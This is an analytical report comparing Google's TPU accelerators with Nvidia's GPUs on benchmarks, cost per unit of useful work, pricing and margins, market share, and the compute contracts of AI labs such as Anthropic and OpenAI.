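TPU 8i can do less arithmetic per second than 8t, but its memory is larger and faster. By the same calculation as for the H100, 8t has to process about 480 tokens together to reach full speed at FP4, Vera Rubin about 460 and 8i about 290. A chip that needs fewer tokens at a time can serve fewer users at once, or answer them faster, without leaving arithmetic capacity unused. TPU 8i also has 384 megabytes of memory on the chip, three times as much as Ironwood, to hold more of the data the model keeps about earlier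 tokens.

Training needs less memory than inference for the same amount of arithmetic. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the training chip, 8t, has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while the inference chip, 8i, has eight. Using fewer stacks helps Google while memory is scarce and expensive.

Without wattages for the TPUs, outsiders cannot compare their peak speed per watt with Nvidia's. Google says only that 8t and 8i do up to twice as much work per watt as Ironwood. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is 2,500 watts per GPU, including cooling, networking and everything else on the site.

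*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) describes two more systems that Google announced in November 2026. TPU 8i Max doubles the computing speed of 8i, which would bring it to about 20 petaflops at FP4, still well below Vera Rubin. TPU 8i Max puts two chips in one package (Tom's Hardware, *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*).

### Why peak figures mislead

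Companies often compare new chips with old ones using different number formats. For example, *Google Cloud unveils eighth-generation TPUs built to support an agentic era* (Hale, 2026) reports that an 8t pod reaches 121 exaflops, up from 42.5 for Ironwood (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops), but the first figure is for FP4 and the second for FP8. Google says that FP4 doubles the speed of the 8t's arrays, so an 8t pod should reach about 60 exaflops at FP8, 1.4 times as much as Ironwood. Work that can use 4-bit numbers gets the full gain, but some calculations need more precision.

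Nvidia often quotes speeds that rely on sparsity. Its tensor cores can skip some multiplications by zero if the zeros in a matrix follow a set pattern, but most large models lack this pattern. Nvidia gives Blackwell Ultra an FP8 speed of 5 petaflops without sparsity and 10 with it. The specification page for the Nvidia GB300 rack lists 720 petaflops at FP8, or 10 per GPU. A buyer who compared this with Ironwood's 4.6 would think Nvidia's chip was more than twice as fast, but without sparsity its peak speed is 8% higher. For Vera Rubin, sparsity raises the FP4 speed from 35 to 50 petaflops.

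Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves, can differ between chips and between generations of the same chip. From TPU v5p to Ironwood, for example, peak speed per watt rose 5.6-fold, but Google's own carbon figures show that electricity emissions per operation actually performed fell only 3.7-fold. If the electricity was equally clean in both cases, real efficiency rose by about two-thirds as much as peak efficiency.

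Specifications can also change after launch. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia gave Vera Rubin's memory speed as 22 trillion bytes a second, but Nvidia now lists 19.2 trillion. Users also can't use all of a chip's memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the usable memory of a Blackwell Ultra GPU at 278 of its 288 gigabytes.

Peak figures remain popular because nearly every maker publishes them. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) uses them to plot more than 100 accelerators by speed and power. Such a chart helps distinguish a phone chip from a data-centre chip, but it doesn't show which of two data-centre chips will train a model faster.

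### MLPerf training results

MLPerf is an industry benchmark to which companies submit their own results. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy. In the June 2026 round, 24 organisations submitted 95 results, and Nvidia's Blackwell systems were fastest in all seven tests, according to 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026).

In the next round, in November, Google submitted ten results, some on Ironwood and some on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, which it also offers to its cloud customers (Google, 2026). None used 8t. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips were again the fastest in every test and that only Nvidia's platform had results in all of them. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Nvidia's systems scaled to 10,240 GPUs and that Google kept pace.

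Vera Rubin came first in six of the seven tests, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026). If Nvidia won all seven, one of its older systems must have won the seventh. Nvidia (2026) reports that Vera Rubin was up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra at the same scale. Vera Rubin's peak speed is 2.3 times Blackwell Ultra's at FP4 and 3.5 times at FP8, so even the largest gain Nvidia measured was smaller than the increase in peak speed at either precision.

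The fastest time in MLPerf does not always come from the most efficient chip. In the June round, the cloud company CoreWeave used 8,192 Blackwell Ultra GPUs to finish the DeepSeek-V3 test in 2.02 minutes. In November, 1,024 Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes. The Rubin system took twice as long but used about a quarter as many GPU-minutes. Rubin's higher speed explains roughly half of that difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the size of CoreWeave's system, because when more chips share the work, each has less to compute and spends more of its time exchanging data.

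MLPerf is better evidence than a specification sheet because the systems have to train a real model. But each company chooses which tests to enter and tunes its software for them, and the training times don't account for the system's price. A run of a few minutes also provides little evidence about failures over several months. Nvidia's wins show that its largest systems are the fastest on these tests, but a typical customer may not get the same advantage.

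MLPerf also has tests for running trained models. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin appeared for the first time in the September 2026 round, and that AMD entered a system with 512 of its MI355X GPUs.

### An outside test of inference

SemiAnalysis published the first outside inference results for Ironwood in September 2026. Ibarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on Ironwood, B200 and B300 chips. They used FP8 on all three, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The table shows the results with 256 requests running at once, when each user received about 20 tokens a second.

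| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, prompts included | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token | 5.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

Ironwood processed about 5% more tokens than either GPU, but its users waited longer for an answer to begin. Across most of the range Ibarra and colleagues tested, it was no faster than Nvidia's chips, though it often performed better for its cost.

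The test used the same settings for all three chips, which put Nvidia's at a disadvantage. Unlike Ironwood, Blackwell can run models in FP4, at some loss of quality. Nvidia's software can also use separate groups of chips to process prompts and generate answers. Google has long used this method for Gemini, but its software for outside customers did not yet have a fully tuned version. Ibarra and colleagues found that Nvidia kept its lead when its chips used FP4. They expect TPU 8i, which supports FP4, to compete with Vera Rubin, but had not tested it.

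The choice of model may have favoured Google. Its engineers picked Qwen3.5 as the first model to tune for the new software, and Ibarra and colleagues say it makes sense for Google to begin with models whose matrices fit its arrays. A customer with a less suitable model could get much worse results until someone writes new routines for it. But the software was still in private testing, so Ironwood will probably get faster.

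### Frontier models trained on TPUs

Google trained Gemini 1.0 on TPU v4 and Gemini 2.5 on v5p, and every generation of Gemini runs on TPUs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses TPUs, mainly for training, according to Ibarra and colleagues.

Gemini shows that a company can train a frontier model without Nvidia's GPUs or CUDA, and that TPUs can keep a very large training run going across several data centres. It does not show that TPUs are faster or cheaper than GPUs, because a lab can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Google also has the unusual advantage that its chip designers, compiler engineers and AI researchers work together for years before a chip comes out, so it has models ready to run on the chip from the first day.

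Anthropic's use of TPUs is better evidence of what other companies can do, since it did not design the chips and could have bought more from Nvidia or Amazon. But Anthropic has far more engineers who can tune software for a new chip than most buyers. It also uses Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so the quality of its models does not show how good TPUs are on their own.

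## What computing on a TPU costs compared with a GPU

The same AI computing costs Google roughly half as much on its own Ironwood chips as it would on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, mostly because Google avoids Nvidia's markup. The largest outside customers seem to get most of that saving. Small customers don't, because Google's hourly list price for Ironwood is higher than what some neoclouds charge for an hour on a B200.

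### The cost of useful work

An accelerator's cost per unit of useful work is

(K + E + M)/(F × u × h).

K is the yearly share of the hardware cost, E is electricity and M is upkeep. F is the chip's peak speed, u is its utilisation and h is the number of hours it is in use each year.

K depends on the price of the hardware, how long it lasts and the cost of borrowing. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the bank HSBC of $3 million for a GB300 rack, or about $42,000 for each of its 72 GPUs. Over five years at 10% interest, that comes to $11,100 a year per GPU. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) puts the useful life of a GPU cluster at four to five years. At four years, K would be 20% higher.

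Electricity costs much less. If the site draws two kilowatts per GPU and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, E is $1,400 a year for each GPU. M covers repairs and staff and, in this example, the building, the cooling and the network outside the rack. SemiAnalysis' *Total cost of ownership* lists similar items, and its model combines them into a cost per chip-hour.

The terms below the line matter just as much. A chip costs twice as much per unit of work if its utilisation halves, or if it stands idle half the time. When a TPU and a GPU are in use for the same number of hours, h cancels out, and the TPU is cheaper if

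TPU cost/GPU cost < (TPU peak speed × TPU utilisation)/(GPU peak speed × GPU utilisation).

Ironwood's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic is 92% of Blackwell Ultra's, so at equal utilisation it is the better buy if it costs less than 92% as much per hour. For running finished models, the comparison can use measured output instead of peak speed and utilisation. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* divides the hourly cost of a GPU by the number of tokens it produces in an hour.

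### Broadcom's margin and Nvidia's

Google decides the overall design of a TPU. Broadcom turns it into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. The table uses Epoch AI's cost estimates for both chips, and the rack price that Patel and colleagues give for Ironwoods sold to Anthropic.

| | Ironwood | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $4,600 to $5,500 | $5,700 to $7,300 |
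| Price of the chip | $9,800 to $14,700 | perhaps $32,000 |
| Price per chip in a finished rack | about $25,000 | $36,000 to $49,000 |

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Google pays $12,000 for an Ironwood. This assumes that Broadcom earns a gross margin of about 60% on TPUs, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. Broadcom does not publish this margin. In early 2024 its chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then around 75%. In 2025 Broadcom told investors that the margin was lower than in the rest of its business. On an earnings call for early fiscal 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50% and said margins on AI chips would be fairly consistent with those on Broadcom's other semiconductors, then 68%. Analysts at UBS estimate 55%. One research firm puts Ironwood's price at $8,000, which would leave Broadcom with a margin below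 40%.

Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025, so at a 60% gross margin Broadcom made a gross profit of about $7 billion. Nvidia makes much more per chip, about $25,600 on a B200 compared with Broadcom's $7,000 on an Ironwood. Spread over five years at 10% interest, those profits add 77 cents to the hourly cost of a B200 and 21 cents to that of an Ironwood. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the full hourly cost in July 2026 at $1.73 for a B200 and $1.03 for an Ironwood. On these assumptions, the difference in gross profit accounts for 56 cents of the 70-cent gap, so most of the TPU's cost advantage would disappear if Nvidia sold its chips at Broadcom's margin.

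Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia earns its margin on the processors, switches, memory and cables in the rack as well as on the GPUs.

An outside customer pays a second margin on a TPU. If Broadcom takes a margin m₁ and Google takes m₂ on top, the total markup on the chip is

1/((1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)).

At margins of 60% for Broadcom and 30% for Google, the customer pays 3.6 times what the chip costs to make. Google would have to raise its margin to 50% for the total to reach the fivefold markup on a B200. A company that rents a GPU also pays two margins, Nvidia's and the cloud company's.

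### Google and three kinds of buyer

SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* distinguishes the cost of running a chip for its designer from the cost for a customer, who also pays the seller's margin. Google's own cost is $1.03 an hour. Test results from Ibarra and colleagues imply a cost of about $1.21 an hour for a lab that buys Ironwood racks. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic pays Google $1.60 an hour to rent an Ironwood.

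The next table applies the formula to these costs. It assumes that every chip reaches 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, which Patel and colleagues consider typical for training on Nvidia's GPUs. One petaflop-hour is the work done in an hour at one petaflop.

| | Cost per chip-hour | Cost per useful petaflop-hour | Utilisation needed to match the GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, owned by a large cloud company | $2.31 | $1.54 | 30% |
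| Ironwood, used by Google | $1.03 | $0.75 | 15% |
| Ironwood, bought in racks | $1.21 | $0.88 | 17% |
| Ironwood, rented by Anthropic | $1.60 | $1.16 | 23% |

Google's engineers could get half as much computing out of each chip as Nvidia's customers do and still roughly break even. A company that rented at Anthropic's price would save 25%, but at only 20% utilisation its cost would be $1.74 per petaflop-hour, 13% more than on the GB300.

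The comparison slightly favors the GB300 over the rented TPUs, because the GB300 figure is the cost to an owner. A company that rented GPUs would also pay the cloud company's margin.

### SemiAnalysis's estimates

Patel and colleagues published the first detailed comparison in November 2025. They estimated that an Ironwood cost Google 44% less per hour than a B200 GPU in a GB200 rack. For an outside customer, the saving was up to 30% compared with the GB200 and 41% compared with the GB300.

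They also estimated that Anthropic would pay 52% less than on the GB300 for the same useful work in training, assuming 40% utilisation on TPUs and 30% on Nvidia's GPUs. At equal utilisation, the saving would be 36%. Their main argument for assuming lower utilisation on GPUs is that Nvidia quotes peak speeds at clock rates its chips cannot sustain. Even in tests that only multiplied large matrices, Hopper GPUs reached about 80% of their quoted peak, and Blackwell between 70% and 80%. Google had less reason to exaggerate because it mostly used TPUs itself. Higher utilisation on TPUs is therefore plausible, but the 40% is still an assumption about what Anthropic's engineers can achieve.

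The 2025 percentages imply an hourly cost of about $2.71 for a GB300 and $1.28 for one of Google's own Ironwoods. SemiAnalysis' figures for July 2026 are 15% to 20% lower for both chips, so the ratio between them has hardly changed. The fall may come from different assumptions about who owns the chips, since the newer figures are for a very large cloud company.

A forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), bases its smaller estimate on the reported value of computing contracts. It concludes that computing without Nvidia might cost at most 25% less, all else equal. Contract values are harder to interpret, because companies rarely disclose how long a contract lasts or whether its stated power covers the whole site. But they include the seller's profit, so they are useful for judging what customers save.

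### Cost per token

In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues combined SemiAnalysis' hourly costs with measured output. The table gives the resulting cost per million tokens, including both prompts and answers, for the open model Qwen3.5 in 8-bit format. For Ironwood, it uses the $1.21 an hour that an outside lab would pay to own the chip.

| Setting | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 requests at once | 3.6 cents | 5.4 cents | 7.0 cents |
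| 100 tokens a second for each user | 18.1 cents | 22.2 cents | 27.6 cents |
| Typical response in 20 seconds | 9.8 cents | 10.6 cents | 13.2 cents |

Google's Ironwood TPU was between 8% and a third cheaper than Nvidia's B200 GPU, but the B200 was slightly cheaper when a typical response took about 30 seconds. Ironwood's cost advantage is largest when it serves many users slowly.

The GPUs in this test were not in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which can make a large difference. Another SemiAnalysis test ran a DeepSeek model on coding work. At 70 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost 3.7 cents on ordinary B300 servers and 0.9 cents on a GB300 rack, although the two kinds of GPU cost almost the same per hour. Ibarra and colleagues found that a GB300 rack using separate GPUs for prompts and answers produced about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, even though they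 counted only Google's own cost for the TPUs. They expect the gap to close once Google's software for outside customers can divide the work the same way.

Ironwood compares less well with Vera Rubin. SemiAnalysis estimates that Vera Rubin costs $3.61 an hour, 3.5 times what an Ironwood costs Google, but its peak 8-bit speed is 3.8 times as high. At equal utilisation, Vera Rubin would be about 8% cheaper for the same 8-bit work, even for Google. Ironwood would still be about half the price for 16-bit work and a quarter cheaper for each byte read from memory, based on the 19.2 trillion bytes a second that Nvidia now lists for Vera Rubin. Google's newer chips should restore some of its lead. Google Cloud says TPU 8i delivers 80% more performance per dollar than earlier TPUs when running large mixture-of-experts models with short delays.

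The testing firm Artificial Analysis came to the opposite conclusion about an older TPU. Aigazine reports that running Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cost $5.13 per million tokens on Trillium, the generation before Ironwood, and $1.06 on an H100. Patel and colleagues object that the test used new, untuned software and a list price of $2.70 an hour that no major customer pays. At Google's three-year rate of $1.22 an hour, the cost would fall to $2.32, still more than twice the H100's, so Trillium's software would also have to become about twice as fast to match the H100.

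### List prices

The Ironwood prices below are for Google's Iowa region and come from *Negotiating Google Cloud When GPU and TPU Capacity Is the Scarce Good*, a guide by Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises Google's customers. The B200 prices are the per-machine prices in Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* in September 2026, divided by the eight GPUs in each machine. Google planned to change some of these prices in November.

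| Price per chip-hour | Ironwood | Trillium | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $12.00 | $2.70 | no figure |
| Reserved for set dates | $8.40 | $1.89 | $11.28 |
| When a chip becomes free | $6.00 | $1.35 | $8.06 |
| One-year commitment | $8.40 | $1.89 | no figure |
| Three-year commitment | $5.40 | $1.22 | no figure |

Even the three-year price of Ironwood is more than five times Google's estimated cost. Large customers pay much less. Redress Compliance expects a company that spends over $1 million a year to get 40% to 50% off, and Anthropic's estimated price of $1.60 is 70% below the three-year rate. Patel and colleagues think Anthropic got an especially good deal because it placed a large order and helped improve the TPU and its software.

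Ironwood, the newer chip, costs 4.4 times as much to rent as Trillium. Google Cloud says its performance per chip is four times as high, which would mean slightly less performance per dollar.

Other clouds rent out Nvidia's GPUs for less than Google does. Spheron, a GPU rental company, reported that in June 2026 Lambda charged $4.99 to $5.29 an hour for a B200 on demand and Runpod charged $5.89. A small company could rent a B200 by the hour for less than Google's three-year price for an Ironwood, if one was available.

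### Who keeps the saving?

The evidence on what TPUs save customers supports different conclusions for large and small customers. One view is that TPUs make computing cheaper for everyone, and another is that Google prices them just below Nvidia's chips and keeps the rest of the savings.

The 2025 estimates imply that an hour on an Ironwood costs Google $1.43 less than an hour on a GB300 would cost Anthropic. At a rent of $1.60 an hour, Anthropic saves $1.11 of this difference and Google keeps 32 cents. On the 2026 figures, a lab that buys its own racks keeps an even larger share of the difference. Google's costs are so low that Patel and colleagues still expect the Anthropic deal to earn a better operating margin than most large contracts for rented GPUs.

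Google's list prices fit the second view better. Ironwood is 26% cheaper than a B200, whether customers reserve dates or wait until a chip is free. Because the discount is the same in both cases, Google may be basing the TPU's price on the GPU's. If Google marked up Ironwood by the same percentage as the B200, customers who wait would pay $4.80 instead of $6.00. In the test by Ibarra and colleagues at 100 tokens a second per user, an Ironwood also produced only about 86% as much as a B200, which would reduce the saving for the same amount of work to 13% at list prices.

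Google has little reason to charge less during a shortage. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in July 2026 that the company was still in a "supply-constrained environment", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said frontier AI development gets capacity first. The real cost of renting out a TPU is the value of what Google could otherwise do with it, which may be far more than $1.03 an hour. Google also presents the TPU as more than cheap hardware. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, as saying that customers who buy a TPU system get "significant added value" from its software.

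TPUs could also help companies that never use them, by forcing Nvidia to offer better terms. Patel and colleagues claim that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips this way before it had installed any TPUs. But they count Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a discount. Nvidia received shares for that money, so it was a discount only to the extent that Nvidia paid more than the shares were worth.

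### The cost of moving software

Comparisons of hourly cost usually leave out the work of getting software to run well on a TPU. SemiAnalysis also lists reliability, debugging, set-up and support among the costs that a price per GPU-hour excludes. The amount of software work varies a lot between models. According to Ibarra and colleagues, a model whose matrices fit the TPU's arrays needs weeks of tuning. One that fits badly needs new low-level routines, which few engineers can write, before it can match a GPU.

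Google Cloud says that TorchTPU lets customers move existing PyTorch programs to TPUs with "minimal changes". It also reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities cut its costs by 30% with Ironwood TPUs, and that the video company Lightricks completed 40% more training steps per day after moving to TPUs. Google chose these examples. Lightricks also rewrote its software in Google's JAX framework at the same time, so some of its gain may have come from the rewrite. Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that outside users struggled to debug their programs because Google had not released the source code of its TPU compiler.

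If a company could rent Ironwoods at Anthropic's price, doing the work of one GB300 would cost $1.74 an hour instead of $2.31, saving about $15,000 over three years. If moving the software cost $10 million and maintaining a second version cost $10 million a year, the company would need to replace about 2,700 GPUs to break even over that period. If the TPUs also stood idle for the first three months while engineers finished the move, the saving would fall to about $10,000 per GPU, and the break-even point would rise to about 4,000 GPUs.

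A company of that size is unlikely to get Anthropic's price, though. At Google's three-year list price, doing the work of one GB300 on Ironwood would cost $5.87 an hour, so the company would do better to rent Nvidia GPUs from a neocloud.

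## Who is buying TPUs and other alternatives to Nvidia

Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the AI computing power that the main chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and Google supplied about a fifth. Google has since begun selling TPUs to other companies, and Anthropic has signed leases for TPU systems worth $161 billion. Even so, Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. A few large buyers with alternatives to Nvidia have won investment, loans or shares from their suppliers, but there is little evidence that any of them got a lower price on Nvidia's chips.

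### Market shares

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents. An Ironwood TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so it counts as about 2.3 H100s. Voronoi's *Ranked* uses the same unit for shipments in the last quarter of 2025.

| Company | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
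| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Most of Epoch AI's own estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If Google's figure is off by up to that much and the others are right, Google's share was between 16% and 29%. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least confident about Amazon.

Nvidia's share looks much larger in money. Suppose Nvidia had shipped only Blackwell Ultras that quarter, at $43,500 each, and Google had received only Ironwoods, at the $12,000 it probably pays Broadcom. Leaving out the other companies, the shares would be:

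| Measure | Nvidia | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 75% | 25% |
| Number of chips | 74% | 26% |
| Spending on chips | 91% | 9% |

Google's real share of the chips was probably higher than this, because some of its TPUs were older, slower models. The gap in spending comes from Nvidia's markup. If Google had paid Nvidia's price for the same computing power, its share of spending would also have been 25%. The markup may be why analysts put Nvidia's share of the accelerator market as high as 86%.

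Google's share of spending will rise as it sells more TPUs to outsiders, even if its chip production doesn't grow. Epoch AI has counted each TPU at the price Google pays its suppliers, but plans to switch to the average price across all TPU customers. An Ironwood in a finished rack costs an outside buyer about $25,000, roughly twice what Google pays for the chip.

Changes in the shares over time are harder to measure because Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other companies. Nvidia's share of the tracked total would have fallen as each rival entered the data, even if the market had not changed. Nvidia's own growth is clearer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

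Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. It is also one of Nvidia's largest customers. Epoch AI attributes about 9% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Google, or roughly $17 billion, compared with the $12 billion to $13 billion Google spent on TPU chips. One industry analyst says Google had to buy so many GPUs because it could not get enough TPUs. Google also needs GPUs for its cloud customers, most of whom still ask for Nvidia.

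### How Google began selling TPUs

For years, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. 龙 reports in *OpenAI拟采购谷歌TPU芯片，英伟达主导地位遭受挑战* that Anthropic, Apple and Citadel Securities all rented them this way. Google then started selling TPUs directly to other data-centre operators, beginning with neoclouds such as Fluidstack.

Anthropic's orders show how quickly the TPU business grew. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to take about one gigawatt of TPU capacity through Google Cloud during 2026. In April 2026, it added about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom, starting in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Anthropic (2026) called the April deal its largest computing commitment so far, but Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic's use of the capacity would depend on Anthropic's commercial success.

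Anthropic leases TPU systems rather than buying them outright. Epoch AI traced about $35 billion of debt that paid for these systems. Lenders agreed partly because Broadcom promised to support much of the debt, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the financing was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Like Nvidia, Broadcom is a chip supplier using its credit to win customers.

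Alphabet does not publish its revenue from TPUs. In October 2026 it told investors that sales of TPU systems had contributed meaningfully to growth at Google Cloud, where revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion.

Many neoclouds see little demand for TPUs. The chief revenue officer of Nebius, Marc Boroditsky, told The Information that 99% of the demand his company sees is for Nvidia's GPUs. The few prospective customers who ask about TPUs are often former Google employees who have used them. Nebius has invested heavily in GPUs, so it has an interest in saying this, and customers who want TPUs have good reason to go to Google instead. But his account is consistent with the high cost of moving software to TPUs, which matters most to small customers.

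### Anthropic's contracts

The most detailed evidence of outside demand is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares to the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, picks out three items linked to TPUs:

- $161.2 billion for five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom
- $114.5 billion for Google Cloud, with no figure for how much of it is for TPUs
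- an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU computing from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031.

Parekh adds these up to roughly $400 billion or more, but only the $161.2 billion is both under contract and certainly for TPUs. The last item is an estimate of future spending, and Anthropic left it out of its table of obligations.

Anthropic has to pay Google Cloud a minimum amount, whatever chips it uses and even if it uses less than that amount in services. In an amended filing a week later, Anthropic put the minimum at $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It owes Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion under similar contracts, though it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

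Figures for Anthropic's total commitments vary too much to be a good measure of its interest in TPUs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion. Sean gives $895.4 billion, based on the amended filing. The $161.2 billion of TPU leases would be 18% of this larger total.

Anthropic could probably pay for the next year's computing even if its growth stopped. It owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months to September 2027, slightly more than a year of revenue at its latest quarterly rate. It also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Later payments are less certain because they depend on revenue several years from now.

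Anthropic is also spending heavily on Nvidia's chips. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, all on Nvidia GPUs, according to Forlini. If it uses the full amount, it will spend about as much per year on these GPUs as on its TPU leases. The first SpaceX contract was much easier to leave, since either side could end it with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital.

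### OpenAI, Oracle and Meta

OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs is much less certain than Anthropic's contracts. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* attributes it to one unnamed person and gives no terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) also relies on one unnamed source, possibly the same one, and reports that OpenAI and Google declined to comment. Some public evidence comes from an OpenAI job ad for an engineer to lead the work of making its frontier models run well on TPUs, for both training and inference.

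Even a large TPU order would leave OpenAI dependent on Nvidia for years. In August 2026 Jensen Huang wrote that OpenAI had committed to spending about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. That is more than three times the value of Anthropic's TPU leases.

Oracle (2026) announced on 27 October that it would offer TPUs in its cloud, making it the first hyperscaler other than Google to do so. It plans to start in 2027 and expand over several years, but has not disclosed prices or quantities (EconoTimes, *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027*, 2026). Oracle is buying the chips itself and expects to rent them to large customers that it shares with Google. It expanded its deal with Nvidia at the same time (Moadel, *Oracle Rises 5% as Google TPUs Come to Oracle Cloud*, 2026), so the TPUs may add to its GPU purchases instead of replacing them.

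Nick Robbins, an executive at CoreWeave, told The Information that Google, Anthropic and Meta use the most TPUs and are also among the largest buyers of GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Meta provided about 13% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

The table separates the TPU deals by how firm they are.

| Buyer | Deal | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leases through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Signed |
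| Anthropic | Google Cloud, including some TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | Signed, with a minimum payment |
| Anthropic | More TPU computing, 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | Anthropic's estimate |
| Oracle | TPUs to rent out from 2027 | Undisclosed | Announced |
| Meta | Current use of TPUs | No figure | Described by a CoreWeave executive |
| OpenAI | Purchase of TPUs | Undisclosed | Reported by unnamed sources |

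### Trainium, AMD, OpenAI's chip and China

Amazon's Trainium also depends heavily on Anthropic. Amazon and Anthropic's April 2026 agreement covers up to five gigawatts of Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips, according to InterCapital, with a $110 billion minimum that runs until April 2036, or about $11 billion a year if spread evenly. Amazon remains a large Nvidia customer and provided about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, as much as Google did.

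AMD sold most of its AI chips in 2024 to Meta and Microsoft. Its largest announced deal since then is with OpenAI, which plans to install six gigawatts of AMD chips, starting with one gigawatt of the MI450 for inference. To get the order, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company. OpenAI receives them in stages as it installs the chips and AMD's share price reaches certain levels. The full stake is worth $16 billion for every $100 of AMD's share price, so it could amount to a large discount on the chips.

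OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, should be in use by the end of 2026. OpenAI designed it with Broadcom, under Richard Ho, who previously worked on Google's TPUs. It will take time to make much difference, because OpenAI still runs mostly on Nvidia's chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI also plans to use chips from Amazon and Cerebras.

In China, export rules have hurt Nvidia's sales more than competition has. According to Epoch AI, chips made for the Chinese market provided about 15% of Nvidia's AI chip sales while it could legally export them. The United States stopped exports of the last such chip, the H20, in April 2025, and Nvidia has since left sales of data-centre chips to China out of its forecasts. Huawei and Cambricon are the main local suppliers that Epoch AI tracks. Huawei shipped 3% of the computing power in Voronoi's comparison, and Epoch AI found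 no evidence of significant sales outside China. These companies can replace Nvidia's chips in China, but for now they put little pressure on its prices elsewhere.

### Nvidia's sales are still growing faster in dollars

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about $56 billion (110%) more than a year earlier. Google Cloud's revenue from all its services grew by less than $16 billion over roughly the same period. Even if all of that growth had come from TPUs, TPU revenue would have grown by just over a quarter as much as Nvidia's. This comparison leaves out the TPUs that Google uses itself, so it is a better guide to the two companies' outside sales than to how much computing they add.

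The contracts with Anthropic will add to TPU sales, but they are spread over many years. The Broadcom leases average about $32 billion a year, less than Nvidia now takes in from data centres every month. The lease payments also include interest, so the chips themselves bring in less. Parekh cites one analyst's estimate that TPU sales will reach $138 billion in 2028. That would be about 19% of what Nvidia's own growth forecast implies for the year to January 2028.

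None of this rules out a fall in Nvidia's share of computing power. Both companies can grow quickly while demand exceeds supply, and Nvidia's revenue also rises when it raises its prices.

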